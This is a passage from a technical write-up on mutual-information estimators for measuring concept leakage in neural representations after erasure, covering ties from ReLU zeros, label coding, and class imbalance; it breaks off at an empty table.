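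Two defaults can mislead someone measuring leakage. The function replaces negative estimates with zero. In the documentation's example, six of ten features score exactly zero, a value the unmodified formula would almost never produce. The function also treats every feature as discrete if the table is in a sparse format, which stores only the nonzero entries. Researchers often store sparse autoencoder features this way. Scikit-learn then counts each distinct activation strength as a separate category, so the estimate has the same upward bias as exact counting on nearly unique values. Converting the table to a dense format makes the function use the neighbor estimator.

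### Information that no single coordinate carries

Scoring features one at a time suits the function's purpose of helping to select features for a classifier. It is less suitable for measuring leakage, because two coordinates can reveal a label together even if neither reveals anything about it alone.

The standard example is XOR, or "exclusive or". Let X₁ and X₂ be independent and uniform on [−1, 1], and let the label be 1 if they have the same sign and 0 if they have opposite signs. Someone who sees only X₁ learns nothing, since X₂ is equally likely to have either sign. The same is true of X₂. Both coordinates together determine the label, so

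I(X₁;Z) = I(X₂;Z) = 0, but I(X₁,X₂;Z) = log 2 = 0.693 nats

With enough data, `mutual_info_classif` gives both coordinates a score near zero. Ross's formula recovers nearly all the information when distances are measured in both coordinates. For 10,000 samples and k = 3, its estimate averages about 0.68 nats, and the small shortfall comes from samples near the lines where a coordinate changes sign. LEACE would leave these data unchanged because the class means are equal. A researcher who then checked each coordinate separately would find no leakage, even though the full representation reveals the label completely.

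The scores also depend on the choice of axes. Rotating the XOR data by 45 degrees gives new coordinates proportional to X₁ + X₂ and X₁ − X₂. The sum tends to be far from zero when the signs agree and close to zero when they differ, so it is informative about the label by itself. The sum and the difference each have 0.347 nats of mutual information with the label, exactly half the total.

Adding up the coordinates' scores can underestimate or overestimate leakage. For XOR, the sum is zero. If two coordinates are copies of each other and each carries 0.216 nats, the sum is 0.432 nats, but the pair carries only 0.216. By the data processing inequality, the largest true score among the coordinates is a lower bound on leakage. A clearly positive score for one coordinate is therefore evidence of leakage, allowing for chance when there are many coordinates, but low scores for all of them don't show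 that the concept has been erased.

Ross's vector version removes this blind spot by measuring distances across all the coordinates at once. It is practical for projections with a few coordinates, but neighbor methods converge very slowly for whole layers. *Conditional Mutual Information Estimation for Mixed Discrete and Continuous Variables* (Mesner and Shalizi, 2019) cites a bias for the underlying entropy estimator that shrinks only about as fast as N^(−1/d).

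## Estimators for data with repeated values

Ross's estimator assumes that no two samples have the same activation. ReLU outputs and low-precision storage both produce repeated values, and a single value shared by many samples, such as the zero of a ReLU, can lower the estimate by several nats. Adding tiny random noise to the activations corrects this, while two later estimators count the ties instead. However, if researchers code the label as 0 and 1, those two estimators can return nearly the same number regardless of how much information about the label leaks into the representation.

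### How ties distort the estimate

In Ross's method, each sample contributes

ξ = ψ(N) − ψ(N_z) + ψ(k) − ψ(m)

where m is the number of other samples, of any class, that are no farther away than the kth nearest neighbor of the same class. The formula assumes that exactly k of those m samples share the sample's class.

Suppose 1,000 samples divide equally between two classes, and 200 of them, 100 from each class, are exactly zero. A zero reveals nothing about the class, so each of these samples should contribute nothing. With k = 3, the distance from a zero to its third nearest neighbor in its class is also zero. The other 199 zeros all lie within that distance, so m = 199. Of these, 99 share the sample's class, but the formula still uses ψ(3):

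ξ = 0.694 + 0.923 − 5.291 = −3.67 nats

Using ψ(99) = 4.590 in place of ψ(3) gives −0.007, close to the correct value. The zeros are a fifth of the data, so the error lowers the whole estimate by 0.73 nats. The estimate would be negative even if the class could be determined with certainty from every nonzero sample.

More data make the error worse, because m grows with the sample size while k stays fixed. With ten times as many samples, each zero's contribution falls by another 2.3 nats.

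A ReLU produces this situation in the running example, where class 0 is uniform on [−1, 1], class 1 is uniform on [−2, 2], and the leakage is 0.216 nats. The ReLU turns half of each class into zeros and leaves the positive half unchanged. The zeros carry no information about the label, so the leakage drops to 0.108 nats. With 1,000 samples and k = 3, Ross's formula gives about −2.2 nats. A program that replaces negative estimates with zero would report no leakage.

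### Breaking ties with noise

Kraskov and colleagues suggest adding noise of about 10⁻¹⁰ to data with repeated values, much as scikit-learn does by default. *Quantifying the informativity of emission lines to infer physical conditions* (2024) also recommends noise or a change of variables, and warns that untreated duplicates can significantly bias the estimate.

For a discrete label, the repair works well. The noise spreads the 200 zeros into a tiny cloud, in which all distances are positive and different. The noise has nothing to do with the label, so the argument that Ross's estimate averages zero without leakage applies inside the cloud. There, ψ(m) averages ψ(200) − ψ(100) + ψ(3), and each zero contributes on average

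ψ(1000) − ψ(500) − ψ(200) + ψ(100) = −0.002 nats

This requires each class to have more than k samples at the atom. The noise is also far smaller than the typical gap between an atom and the other data, so it leaves the true leakage almost unchanged.

Adding noise makes the estimate less precise than counting. If a coordinate were zero for all 10,000 samples, a table of counts would give exactly zero leakage. With noise and k = 3, the estimate would typically be a few thousandths of a nat above or below zero.

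Kraskov and colleagues suggest noise of 10⁻¹⁰ for double-precision (64-bit) numbers. In a 32-bit format, neighboring numbers just above 1 are about 10⁻⁷ apart, so adding 10⁻¹⁰ to an activation of 1 does not change it. Adding it to an exact zero does, because the format's numbers are much closer together near zero. Researchers should therefore convert activations to 64 bits before adding the noise.

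Larger noise does not work, because it blurs real differences between the classes. The table shows the true leakage in the running example after applying the ReLU and then adding uniform noise.

| Range of the noise | True leakage (nats) |
|---|---|
| No noise | 0.108 |
| ±10⁻¹⁰ | 0.108 |
| ±0.1 | 0.098 |
| ±1 | 0.032 |

The noise has destroyed the missing information, so a better estimator cannot recover it.

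### Counting the ties instead

Gao and colleagues built an estimator that needs no noise. It treats each sample as follows:

1. Measure the *joint distance* to every other sample. This is the larger of the distance between the activations and the difference between the labels, written as numbers. Let ρ be the kth smallest joint distance.
2. If ρ is positive, set k̃ = k. If ρ is zero, set k̃ to the number of other samples with the same activation and the same label.
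3. Let n_x be the number of other samples whose activations lie within ρ, including any at exactly that distance. Let n_z be the same count for the labels.
4. Compute ξ = ψ(k̃) + log N − log(n_x + 1) − log(n_z + 1).

The estimate is the average of ξ. Assume for now that the numbers for different labels are very far apart, so that a sample's nearest joint neighbors share its label. For one of the 200 zeros above, k̃ = 99, n_x = 199 and n_z = 499, which gives ξ = −0.015 instead of −3.67.

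Gao and colleagues prove that the average estimate converges to the true mutual information under three conditions:

- k grows without limit as N grows, but slowly enough that k log N / N goes to zero.
- Only finitely many combinations of activation and label have positive probability.
- The logarithm of the density ratio has a finite average size.

The last condition always holds when the label has finitely many values. The variance also goes to zero if k grows more slowly than √N / log N.

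If k does not grow as required, the printed formula can be substantially biased. Suppose the activations are continuous and independent of a label with two equally common classes, so the true mutual information is zero. At k = 3, the formula averages −0.27 nats, however large the sample. In a continuous region, n_x equals Ross's m, and log(n_x + 1) exceeds ψ(n_x) by about 1.5/n_x. This gap is large at k = 3, where a neighborhood contains only about six samples. At k = 100, it lowers the estimate by only about 0.0075 nats.

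A reviewer of the paper by Gao and colleagues asked whether the estimator also converges for a fixed k, as related estimators do. This example shows that the formula as printed does not. The errors reported for the paper's experiments shrink with sample size, so the experiments presumably used a large k or a variant of the formula.

The formula is also biased when the data consist entirely of atoms. Suppose a model quantizes a coordinate to 30 values that are equally common within each of two equally sized classes, so there is no leakage. With 10,000 samples, a plug-in table of counts has a bias of +0.0015 nats. The estimator of Gao and colleagues has a bias of about −0.0076 nats, which is five times as large. A table of counts with a bias correction is better for such data.

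### Four tests against binning and noise

Gao and colleagues compared their estimator with fixed bins, adaptive bins, and the estimator of Kraskov and colleagues with and without Gaussian noise. They averaged the squared error over 250 trials in each of four experiments.

| Data | True information (nats) | Result for the new estimator |
|---|---|---|
| Half the pairs from a correlated Gaussian, half on four points | 1.292 | The only one whose error fell as the sample grew |
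| Five labels and a continuous variable | 1.055 | Lowest error |
| Two independent copies of the five-label data | 2.110 | Much better than fixed bins |
| Three independent copies | 3.165 | Much better than fixed bins, but worse than added noise |
| An exponential variable and a Poisson count | 0.301 | About as good as adaptive bins |
| The same, with 15% of counts replaced by zero | 0.256 (as stated) | Lowest error |

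In the first experiment, the Gaussian has a correlation of 0.9. On the four points, each variable is 1 or −1, and the two variables are equal 90% of the time. The true value follows from a rule that Foresti, Franzese and colleagues (2026) proved in *Towards Diverse and Comprehensive Benchmarks for Mutual Information Estimation*. When the parts of a mixture never share a value, the total mutual information is the average information within the parts plus the entropy of the choice between them. Here that is 0.415 + 0.184 + 0.693 = 1.292 nats. The original estimator of Kraskov and colleagues failed on these data because of the repeated points.

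The five-label experiment mentioned earlier with Ross's estimator comes closest to measuring leakage. Neighboring labels overlap by half, so only the outermost unit at each end contains a single label. Together, these two regions hold a fifth of the data. Everywhere else, two labels are equally likely, so the mutual information is log 5 − 0.8 log 2 = 1.055 nats.

Gao and colleagues' comparison with noise gives little evidence about tiny noise, because the levels they name have standard deviations of 0.5 and 0.7, which is large for labels spaced one apart. With three copies of the data, adding noise gave a smaller error than their estimator, but the result changed a great deal between those two levels, so they rightly conclude that such a method is unstable. Noise of 10⁻¹⁰ is too small to blur the values, and its effect does not depend on the exact level.

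The true value that Gao and colleagues give for the last experiment is slightly too high. They multiply 0.301 by 0.85, which would be correct if an observer could tell the inserted zeros from ordinary Poisson zeros. The two look the same, so the true value is about 0.230 nats instead of 0.256. An estimator that converged to the truth would appear to have an error of 0.026 nats.

The paper also tests the estimator on applications with missing data. Gao and colleagues replaced some values in simulated measurements of 20 genes with zeros, as happens in single-cell sequencing, and then ranked pairs of genes by estimated mutual information. Their estimator recovered the gene interaction network better than the alternatives. However, neither these data nor the four experiments pair a categorical label with a variable that is partly continuous and partly an atom, such as a ReLU output.

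### Mesner and Shalizi's changes

Mesner and Shalizi made several changes to the estimator, one of which concerns samples near an atom. In the running example, each class has 500 samples, about 250 of which are zero after the ReLU. If an activation of 0.001 has fewer than three positive samples of its class within 0.001 of it, its third nearest neighbor is one of the zeros, so ρ = 0.001. All 500 zeros count toward n_x, including the 250 of the same class, but Gao's rule keeps k̃ = 3 because ρ is positive. The sample's contribution is about −4.6 nats.

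On average this happens to k/2 samples per class, or three samples in all, which lowers the estimate by 0.014 nats. Mesner and Shalizi instead set k̃ to the number of samples within the joint distance ρ, including every tie at the boundary. For this sample k̃ is then about 250, and the contribution is close to zero.

They also use the counts without adding 1, and choose between digammas and logarithms according to whether there are ties:

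- If k̃ = k, then ξ = ψ(k) + ψ(N) − ψ(n_x) − ψ(n_z).
- If k̃ > k, then ξ = log k̃ + log N − log n_x − log n_z.

The first line is almost identical to Ross's formula, so it does not have the large bias of the Gao formula at small k. The second line is nearly the plug-in formula for counts. For a coordinate with 30 equally common values and no leakage, the bias is about −0.0014 nats with 10,000 samples, similar in size to the histogram's bias but opposite in sign.

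The table gives approximate average estimates for the running example after the ReLU, with 1,000 samples, k = 3 and the labels far apart.

| Method | Average estimate (nats) |
|---|---|
| True leakage | 0.11 |
| Ross, with ties left in | −2.20 |
| Ross, with noise of 10⁻¹⁰ | 0.11 |
| Gao and colleagues, as printed | −0.08 |
| Mesner and Shalizi | 0.11 |

As a last step, Mesner and Shalizi replace a negative average with zero, which biases small estimates upward, but they turned this step off for their own plots. Popescu, Gerhardus and Runge (2023) note in *Non-parametric Conditional Independence Testing for Mixed Continuous-Categorical Variables* that the released code does not seem to apply the step either. They found in preliminary experiments that it can harm independence tests.

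The estimator also covers *conditional* mutual information, I(X;Z|W), which is the information that X provides about Z when a third variable W is already known. In the chest X-ray study described earlier, W would be the diagnosis. The joint distance then includes W, and the contribution of a sample without ties becomes

ξ = ψ(k) − ψ(n_xw) − ψ(n_zw) + ψ(n_w)

Here n_xw is the number of samples within ρ in both X and W, and the other counts are defined the same way. If W is constant, n_w is N and the formula reduces to the one above.

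The conditions for convergence differ slightly from those of Gao and colleagues. Here k must grow without limit while k/N goes to zero, and the density ratio must be bounded. The ratio is always bounded for a label with finitely many classes, because it cannot exceed 1/p(z). The proof allows infinitely many atoms as long as they are not dense anywhere.

Mesner and Shalizi bound how far an estimate can deviate from its average, but the bound is too loose to be much use at ordinary sample sizes. At k = 7, guaranteeing a deviation below 0.1 nats with 95% confidence would take about 27 billion samples, even if the bound's dimension-dependent constant were only 1. They also prove that the estimate goes to zero as W gains coordinates, provided each new one keeps adding entropy. A low estimate of conditional leakage may therefore reflect the number of coordinates in W rather than low leakage.

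Their simulations used k = 7 and between 100 and 1,000 samples, with 100 data sets of each size. The four tests were:

- An insect lays a random number of eggs, and each survives with probability 1/2. The laying rate gives no information about the number of survivors once the number of eggs is known, so the true value is zero.
- A version of the five-label test has three labels and an unrelated third variable. The true value is 0.637 nats.
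- Two binary variables agree 80% of the time, again with an unrelated third variable. The true value is 0.193 nats.
- A mixture like the one in Gao's first experiment has a correlation of 0.8 and 80% agreement on the four points. The true value is 1.045 nats.

Mesner and Shalizi report that their estimator did better at every sample size than a method for continuous data and two conditional versions of Gao's estimator. They show the results only as plots. Their formulas for two of the true values appear to contain errors, giving 0.405 nats for the three-label test and 0.744 nats for the mixture. If the comparison used those values, it would have favored estimators that underestimate the true value.

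Binning can also handle atoms. *Estimating Conditional Mutual Information for Discrete-Continuous Mixtures using Multi-Dimensional Adaptive Histograms* (Marx, Yang and van Leeuwen, 2021) shows that the conditional mutual information of such mixtures can still be written as a sum of suitably defined entropies, and estimates it with histograms that adapt to the data.

### Labels that are too close together

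So far the labels have been far apart. But in practice, researchers usually code a binary label as 0 and 1, and Mesner and Shalizi set the distance between any two different categories to 1. With these distances, the result depends on the scale of the activations, as it does with the estimator of Kraskov and colleagues.

This coding is harmless when the kth nearest neighbor of the same class is less than 1 away, because every sample of another class is at least 1 away in joint distance. Activations can be much farther apart than that. Suppose fewer than k samples of any class lie within distance 1 of a given sample. Its kth joint neighbor is then simply the sample with the kth nearest activation, whatever its label. If there are no ties, n_x = k. Every label lies within ρ, so n_z = N − 1. The contribution becomes

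- Gao and colleagues: ψ(k) + log N − log(k + 1) − log N = ψ(k) − log(k + 1)
- Mesner and Shalizi: ψ(k) + ψ(N) − ψ(k) − ψ(N − 1) = 1/(N − 1)

For k = 3, the first expression is −0.46 nats and the second is practically zero. Neither depends on the labels, so the estimate is the same whether the representation reveals the label completely or not at all.

In an intermediate case, at least k samples lie within distance 1 but fewer than k of them share the sample's class. The kth joint distance is then exactly 1, and again every label lies within it. The sample's contribution to Mesner and Shalizi's estimate is still close to zero, while its contribution to Gao's is −0.46 nats or lower, because n_x is at least k.

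Multiplying the activations in the running example by 10,000 leaves the leakage at 0.216 nats, but with 1,000 samples the third nearest neighbor is now typically tens of units away. With labels coded as 0 and 1, Gao's formula gives about −0.46 nats and Mesner and Shalizi's gives about zero.

Rescaling each coordinate to unit variance does not prevent the failure when there are many coordinates. For example, samples might have 12 independent Gaussian coordinates with unit variance, with the distance between two samples defined as their largest difference in any coordinate. Two random samples then differ by less than 1 in a given coordinate with probability 0.52, and in all 12 with probability 0.0004. Among 10,000 samples split equally between two classes, a sample therefore has on average only two neighbors of its own class within distance 1, and with hundreds of coordinates it would almost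 never have any.

The remedy is to space the labels farther apart than any two activations. In the rescaled running example, the activations lie between −20,000 and 20,000, so labels of 0 and 100,000 are far enough apart. If each class has more than k members, the search then stays within the class, as in Ross's method, and n_z = N_z − 1. Mesner and Shalizi's estimator again gives about 0.216 nats. Gao's printed formula still needs a larger k.

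This choice is easy to overlook in software. *mixed KSG*, the Python code from Gao and colleagues, takes both variables as numeric arrays, so the user has to choose the numbers for the label. A simple check is to compare n_z with N_z − 1 for each sample. If n_z is larger, the neighborhood includes samples from another class. Shuffling the labels does not reveal the problem, because the real and shuffled data give the same estimate.

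Popescu and colleagues observed this failure in tests of conditional independence with 1,000 samples. They rescaled the continuous variables to lie between 0 and 1, so no two samples could be more than 1 apart. With this scaling, any sample whose category has k or fewer members contributes nothing to Mesner and Shalizi's estimate. The test detected fewer real dependencies as k increased. In one setting with four categories and a very large k, the estimates for both the real and the permuted data were exactly zero, which gives a p-value of about 1.

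They make the distance between different categories infinite. For plain leakage, this combines Ross's neighborhoods with Mesner and Shalizi's treatment of ties. They also set k as a fraction of the smallest category's size, so that every sample has enough neighbors. Their version stayed reliable whether or not they rescaled the data, and did best when the dependence existed in only one category. The original was slightly better in higher dimensions when every category showed the dependence.

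Another approach avoids distances between categories by estimating up to eight entropies and combining them. Popescu and colleagues found that this approach had little bias but higher variance, and that in several tests it produced too many false positives for dependence.

### Mixture tests in a 2026 benchmark

Foresti and colleagues compare two nearest-neighbor methods with several neural ones on continuous, discrete and mixed data. They derive exact values for generalized versions of Gao's first two experiments, but report results for only two mixed tests. In one, the label is a Gaussian variable rounded to a few levels. In the other, a uniform random number is added to an integer label. The table shows the error of the Kraskov estimator with 10,000 samples.

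| True information (nats) | Rounded Gaussian | Integer plus uniform |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| 1 | 0.02 | 0.01 |
| 2 | 0.03 | 0.02 |
| 4 | 0.09 | 0.06 |
| 6 | 0.24 | 0.17 |
| 8 | 0.88 | 0.54 |
| 10 | 6.12 | 1.64 |

This estimator was at least as accurate as every neural method up to 8 nats and needed far less compute. A binary label carries at most 0.69 nats, so the first two rows are the relevant ones for most leakage measurements. Their results are encouraging, but an error that rounds to 0.00 can be as large as 0.005 nats, which may exceed the leakage left after erasure.

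The other nearest-neighbor method, a weighted version of the Kozachenko–Leonenko entropy estimator, returned zero in almost every mixed test, probably because it estimates separate entropies, which fails for a discrete variable.

The benchmark also favors very small neighborhoods. For the rounded Gaussian, the Kraskov estimator's average error rose from 2.23 nats at k = 1 to 3.63 nats at k = 20. However, these averages cover true mutual information values far above the entropy of a typical label, where large neighborhoods blur fine detail. They do not show that k = 1 is best for small leakage, where random scatter matters more.

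In their one test on learned representations, Foresti and colleagues paired image embeddings from the same class, so that the two embeddings shared only the class, which carried up to 2.3 nats. The Kraskov estimator's error was at most 0.01 nats with 16 coordinates, but with 512, computing the distances exceeded their time limit. The network kept the classes easy to tell apart, whereas erasure is meant to make them overlap. Neither of the mixed tests has an atom in its continuous variable, so the benchmark does not test how the estimators handle the exact zeros that a ReLU produces.

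## Rare concepts and class imbalance

Many concept labels are imbalanced. For example, a medical condition or a minority dialect may apply to one input in a hundred. This imbalance changes the true mutual information between the representation and the label, and makes it harder to estimate because the rare class has few samples.

### How leakage depends on class frequencies

In the running example, class 0 is uniform on [−1, 1] and class 1 is uniform on [−2, 2]. Keep both densities fixed and let p be the frequency of class 1. The leakage is then

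I = (1 − p) log( 2/(2 − p) ) + (p/2) log( 1/(2 − p) ) + (p/2) log( 1/p )

The terms cover class 0, the inner half of class 1 and the outer half of class 1.

| Frequency of class 1 | Label entropy (nats) | Leakage (nats) | Leakage / label entropy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.693 | 0.216 | 31% |
| 10% | 0.325 | 0.129 | 40% |
| 1% | 0.056 | 0.025 | 44% |

The leakage falls because the label is easier to predict without the representation. When class 1 makes up 1% of the samples, always guessing class 0 is right 99% of the time. The share of the label entropy rises because half of class 1 lies where class 0 never occurs, so those samples can be classified with certainty however rare they are. As p approaches zero, the share slowly approaches 50%.

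Making class 0 rare instead lowers the leakage as a share of label entropy. When class 0 makes up 10% of samples, the leakage is 0.064 nats, or 20% of the label entropy. At 1%, it is 0.007 nats, or 12%. Every class 0 sample lies where class 1 also occurs, so no observation can identify the rare class with certainty.

The same dependence is familiar in medicine, where the information a diagnostic test provides depends on how common each disease was before testing (Benish, 2020, *A Review of the Application of Information Theory to Clinical Diagnostic Testing*).

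### Raw and normalized leakage

Raw leakage, I(X;Z), is the average number of nats an observer learns about the label of an input from this population. Normalized leakage, I(X;Z)/H(Z), is the fraction of the label's uncertainty that observing X removes. A developer answering a question on GitHub recommended dividing by H(Z) because the true information cannot exceed it, but warned that estimates of the ratio can still fall outside the range from 0 to 1.

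Some studies of clustering instead divide mutual information by an average of both variables' entropies. Jerdee, Kirkley and Newman (2023) argue in *Normalized mutual information is a biased measure for classification and community detection* that this symmetric version depends spuriously on the output of the algorithm being evaluated. Binned activations have a similar problem. In the running example with balanced classes, four and eight equal-width bins both give 0.216 nats of mutual information, but the symmetric value drops from 22% with four bins to 16% with eight because the bin index has more entropy.

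Neither raw nor normalized leakage can rank erasers across datasets. Suppose one team tests its eraser on balanced data and another on data where class 1 makes up 1%, and both erasers leave the same densities as in the running example. The second eraser looks nearly nine times better by raw leakage but worse by normalized leakage, at 44% against 31%.

On a single dataset, H(Z) is the same for every eraser, so both measures rank the erasers in the same order. That ranking may change on a dataset with different class proportions. Suppose eraser A leaves class 1 as the wide class and eraser B leaves class 0 as the wide class. On balanced data, they tie at 0.216 nats. If class 1 makes up 1% of the data, A leaks 0.025 nats and B leaks 0.007. If class 0 makes up 1%, the order reverses.

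Normalizing by the label entropy also magnifies estimation errors when a class is rare. An error of 0.0015 nats is 0.2% of the label entropy when two classes are balanced, but nearly 3% when one of them makes up 1% of the examples.

### Ten rare samples in thirty bins

For a label that is independent of X, the histogram's bias formula, (B − 1)(K − 1)/(2N), does not depend on the class frequencies. As one class becomes rarer, the leakage shrinks but the bias stays the same. With 30 bins and N = 10,000, the bias is 0.0015 nats, which is less than 1% of the leakage in the balanced example and 6% of the leakage when class 1 makes up 1% of the data. With N = 1,000, the formula gives 0.0145 nats, or 59% of the true leakage of 0.025 nats in the 1% case.

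That last figure is unreliable because the formula assumes that observed frequencies are close to the true ones, and a 1% class here has only 10 samples for 30 bins. The expected count is a third of a sample per bin, so about 21 bins contain no rare samples, and a bin with one has three times its expected count.

With equal-count bins, the estimate depends almost entirely on how many rare samples happen to share a bin. It is lowest, at 0.011 nats, when all ten fall in separate bins. The average over shuffled labels is about 0.013 nats, so the formula overcorrects slightly. Its chi-square distribution is less accurate, putting 95% of chance estimates below 0.021 nats when the actual limit is roughly 0.016. A researcher who used the chi-square limit would dismiss an estimate of 0.018 as chance.

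Shuffling the labels gives the correct limit because it preserves the class counts. The *Non-parametric Entropy Estimation Toolbox* on GitHub has a function that does this and returns the average and a 95% interval from a chosen number of shuffles.

The bias formula gives impossible values with fewer bins when one class is rare than when the classes are balanced. For 1,000 samples and a 1% class, the nominal bias exceeds the label entropy once there are more than 113 bins.

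Rules based on the total sample size do not detect this problem. *Hippocampal Representation of Touch-Guided Behavior in Rats* accepts the bias formula if there are at least two to four times as many trials as values of the experimental variable. A thousand samples with a binary label easily meet that condition. *Efficient population coding of naturalistic whisker motion in the ventro-posterior medial thalamus* uses a better criterion, equivalent to the ratio N_z/B. That ratio is only 1/3 for the rare class here, and good corrections need a ratio of about three.

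Using fewer bins puts more observations in each bin but can lose most of the information. *Confirmation bias through selective readout of information encoded in human parietal cortex* used three bins, which left at least nine observations in each. In the running example with a 1% class, three equal-width bins capture only 0.002 of the 0.025 nats of mutual information.

More elaborate corrections may help. *To BEE or Not to BEE* (2025) compared entropy estimators on many random joint distributions and found that Chao–Shen and Chao–Wang–Jost approached the true values fastest. *Estimating the Mutual Information between two Discrete, Asymmetric Variables with Limited Samples* (2019) proposes a method for cases where one variable has many states and the other only a few, as with activation bins and a concept label. The method assumes that states cannot be grouped by closeness, but neighboring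 activation bins can be.

No correction removes sampling variation. With 30 equal-width bins and 10 rare samples among 1,000, the plug-in estimate for the running example averages about 0.030 nats. Variation in how many rare samples fall beyond ±1 by itself gives the estimate a standard deviation of about 0.008 nats, a third of the true leakage.

### Neighborhoods around rare samples

Ross's estimator uses the distance from each sample to its kth nearest neighbor of the same class as a radius. When a class is rare, its members are far apart, so both this radius and m, the number of samples within it, are large. The table shows typical values for a class 1 sample near the center of the running example, with N = 10,000 and k = 3.

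| Frequency of class 1 | N_z | Radius | m |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 5,000 | 0.0012 | 9 |
| 10% | 1,000 | 0.006 | 57 |
| 1% | 100 | 0.06 | 597 |

Large neighborhoods blur the places where the class proportions change. With 100 rare samples, this lowers the estimate by only about 0.001 nats. With 10 rare samples among 1,000, the typical radius is 0.6. Class 0 never occurs at 1.3, but a radius of 0.6 around a class 1 sample there reaches down to 0.7 and takes in about 150 class 0 samples, so the sample contributes about 0.6 nats instead of the correct 4.6. The whole estimate averages about 0.010 nats, against a true value of 0.025. Using k = 1 raises the average to about 0.02 but adds noise.

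In this example, the uncorrected histogram overestimates the mutual information and Ross's estimator underestimates it, so the two can err in opposite directions on the same data.

If a class has k or fewer members, its samples have no kth neighbor of their own class and Ross's formula is undefined. For such a class, scikit-learn reduces k to N_z − 1, so a class of two samples gets k = 1. This is fairly harmless, because the argument that the estimate averages zero without leakage works for any k, even one that differs between classes. The contribution from a class of two is still noisy.

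If a class has only one sample, the function drops that sample and reduces N. A test in Debian's *test_mutual_info.py* shows that this is deliberate. It adds one sample with a new label and checks that the estimate does not change. If a binary label has only one positive example, only the negative class remains and the function returns zero. Dropping many such labels can remove much of the information being measured. For example, a hundred labels that occur once each among 1,000 samples account for 0.69 nats of label entropy.

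With two labels coded as numbers far apart, as the method requires, the mixture estimator of Gao and colleagues fails when a class has k or fewer members. The kth nearest joint neighbor of each sample in that class then belongs to the other class, so the radius covers the whole dataset and the sample contributes ψ(k) − log N to the average. This failure is more likely because the printed formula needs a large k to avoid bias. With k = 100 and N = 10,000, the 100 samples of a 1% class add −0.046 nats to the estimate, when their correct contribution is +0.020.

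### Kernel estimates for each class

A kernel density estimate uses a window of a chosen width, called the *bandwidth*, instead of a fixed number of neighbors. In the simplest version, with one coordinate, the density at x is the share of other samples within h of x, divided by the window's length, 2h.

Moon, Sricharan and Hero (2017), in *Ensemble Estimation of Mutual Information*, apply this to a continuous X and a discrete label in three steps:

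1. Estimate each class density f_z from that class's samples alone, with a bandwidth proportional to N_z^(−1/(2d)), where d is the number of coordinates.
2. Estimate the overall density f from all the samples, with a bandwidth proportional to N^(−1/(2d)).
3. Average log(f_z/f) over the samples of each class, and combine the classes with weights N_z/N.

With one coordinate, the window for a 1% class is ten times as wide as the window for the whole dataset. The wider window makes the rare class's density estimate less noisy. But because the two density estimates use different windows, their errors at the edges of the data don't cancel the way they largely do with Ross's shared radius.

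Moon and colleagues reduce the remaining bias by combining estimates at many bandwidths. If the error were exactly proportional to h, doubling the estimate at h and subtracting the estimate at 2h would remove it. Their method solves for weights that nearly cancel several such error terms. It also keeps the weights small, because large weights of opposite sign amplify noise. They recommend using 30 to 60 bandwidths. The mean squared error then shrinks in proportion to 1/N if the densities have at least d derivatives. The running example does not meet this condition because its overall density jumps at −1 and 1.

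A rare class also limits how small the bandwidths can be, because every sample must have a density above zero. If the nearest sample of the same class is 0.5 away, the bandwidth must be at least 0.5. A class with only one sample has no density estimate.

Moon and colleagues tested the method on unequal classes, with the rarest making up 5% of the data. The combined estimate had a lower error than an estimate from a single bandwidth. However, the tests measured Rényi information, a related quantity that here averages the square root of a density ratio instead of its logarithm. They don't show how well the method measures Shannon leakage for a class that makes up 1% of the data.

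*A Measure of Dependence Between Discrete and Continuous Variables* (2017) also estimates the mutual information of a discrete and a continuous variable with kernels.

### Giving every class the same weight

In *Conditional Dependence via Shannon Capacity*, Gao, Kannan and colleagues (2016) imagine a city with very few smokers where smoking inevitably causes lung cancer. Smoking explains little of the city's cancer, but its potential effect is very large. They therefore distinguish a cause's influence at its current frequency from its potential influence. Similarly, when a class is rare, the raw leakage will be small even if an eraser leaves the class easy to recognize.

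One way to measure how distinguishable the classes are is to give them equal weight:

I_eq = (1/K) Σ_z KL(f_z ‖ f̄), where f̄ = (1/K) Σ_z f_z

This is the unweighted Jensen–Shannon divergence. In the running example it is 0.216 nats whether class 1 makes up 50% of the data or 1%.

Ross adapts the nearest-neighbor estimator to this quantity by weighting the terms in its averages so that every class counts equally. A sample of class z gets weight N/(K N_z). The overall density needs the same weights. If m remained a plain count, the 1% example would give 0.98 nats, which exceeds log 2, the maximum for two equally weighted classes.

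The 2016 formula of Gao and colleagues weights both parts. For a discrete label it is

Î_eq = (1/N) Σ_i w_i [ ψ(k) + log N − log(N_z − 1) − log m̃ ]

Here w_i is the weight of sample i, N_z is the size of its class, and m̃ is the total weight of the other samples that are closer to sample i than its kth nearest neighbor of the same class. If the rare class makes up 1% of the samples, each neighbor from that class counts as 50 samples and each neighbor from the common class counts as about half a sample.

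Such unequal weights cause trouble at small k. With N = 10,000 and k = 3, only about 1.5% of class 0 neighborhoods in the inner region contain a rare sample. In the rest, m̃ reflects class 0 alone. The printed formula averages about 0.57 nats, against a true value of 0.216. Part of the error comes from mixing logarithms with digammas, since the formula averages about 0.37 nats even for balanced classes. A larger k for the common class would help, because at k = 1,000 its neighborhoods would contain about five rare samples each.

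For a single coordinate, Gao and colleagues prove convergence only when k is above roughly log N and below √N/(5 log N). No k meets both conditions until N is close to a million, so the proof has little bearing on ordinary datasets.

Researchers can also choose other weights. In *Limits to the rate of information transmission through the MAPK pathway*, Grabowski, Czyż and colleagues (2019) weight the neighbor counts by the class probabilities they want to study. The documentation for their software, *Channel Capacity Estimator* (on PyPI), includes an example with three overlapping Gaussian classes of 10,000 samples each. The estimated mutual information is 0.955 bits with equal weights and 1.007 bits with weights of 1/3, 1/6 and 1/2.

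The largest value over all possible weights is the *channel capacity*, which was 1.015 bits in that example. In the running example it is 0.223 nats, reached when class 1 makes up 40%. Gao and colleagues prefer capacity because the equal-weight value depends on how the labels are divided. If annotators split class 1 into two labels with identical densities, the equal-weight value in the running example falls from 0.216 to 0.174 nats, although the representation has not changed, while the capacity stays at 0.223 nats.

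Grabowski and colleagues found overestimates of between 1.5% and 3.5% in their accuracy checks, but they used equal numbers of samples per class. Choosing the weights in the formula does not make up for having too few samples of a rare class.

### Subsampling and stratified resampling

Ross also suggests drawing equal numbers of samples from each class. If 100 of 10,000 samples are rare, we keep all 100, draw 100 of the 9,900 common ones, and apply the ordinary formula to these 200. This *subsampling* estimates the equal-weight quantity, not the leakage in the original population.

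A histogram can estimate the same quantity without discarding data by computing each class's bin frequencies separately and giving the classes equal weight. The table compares three ways of using 30 bins on these 10,000 samples. The biases are approximate and assume that the label is independent of X.

| Method | Quantity estimated | True value (nats) | Bias (nats) | Bias / true value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
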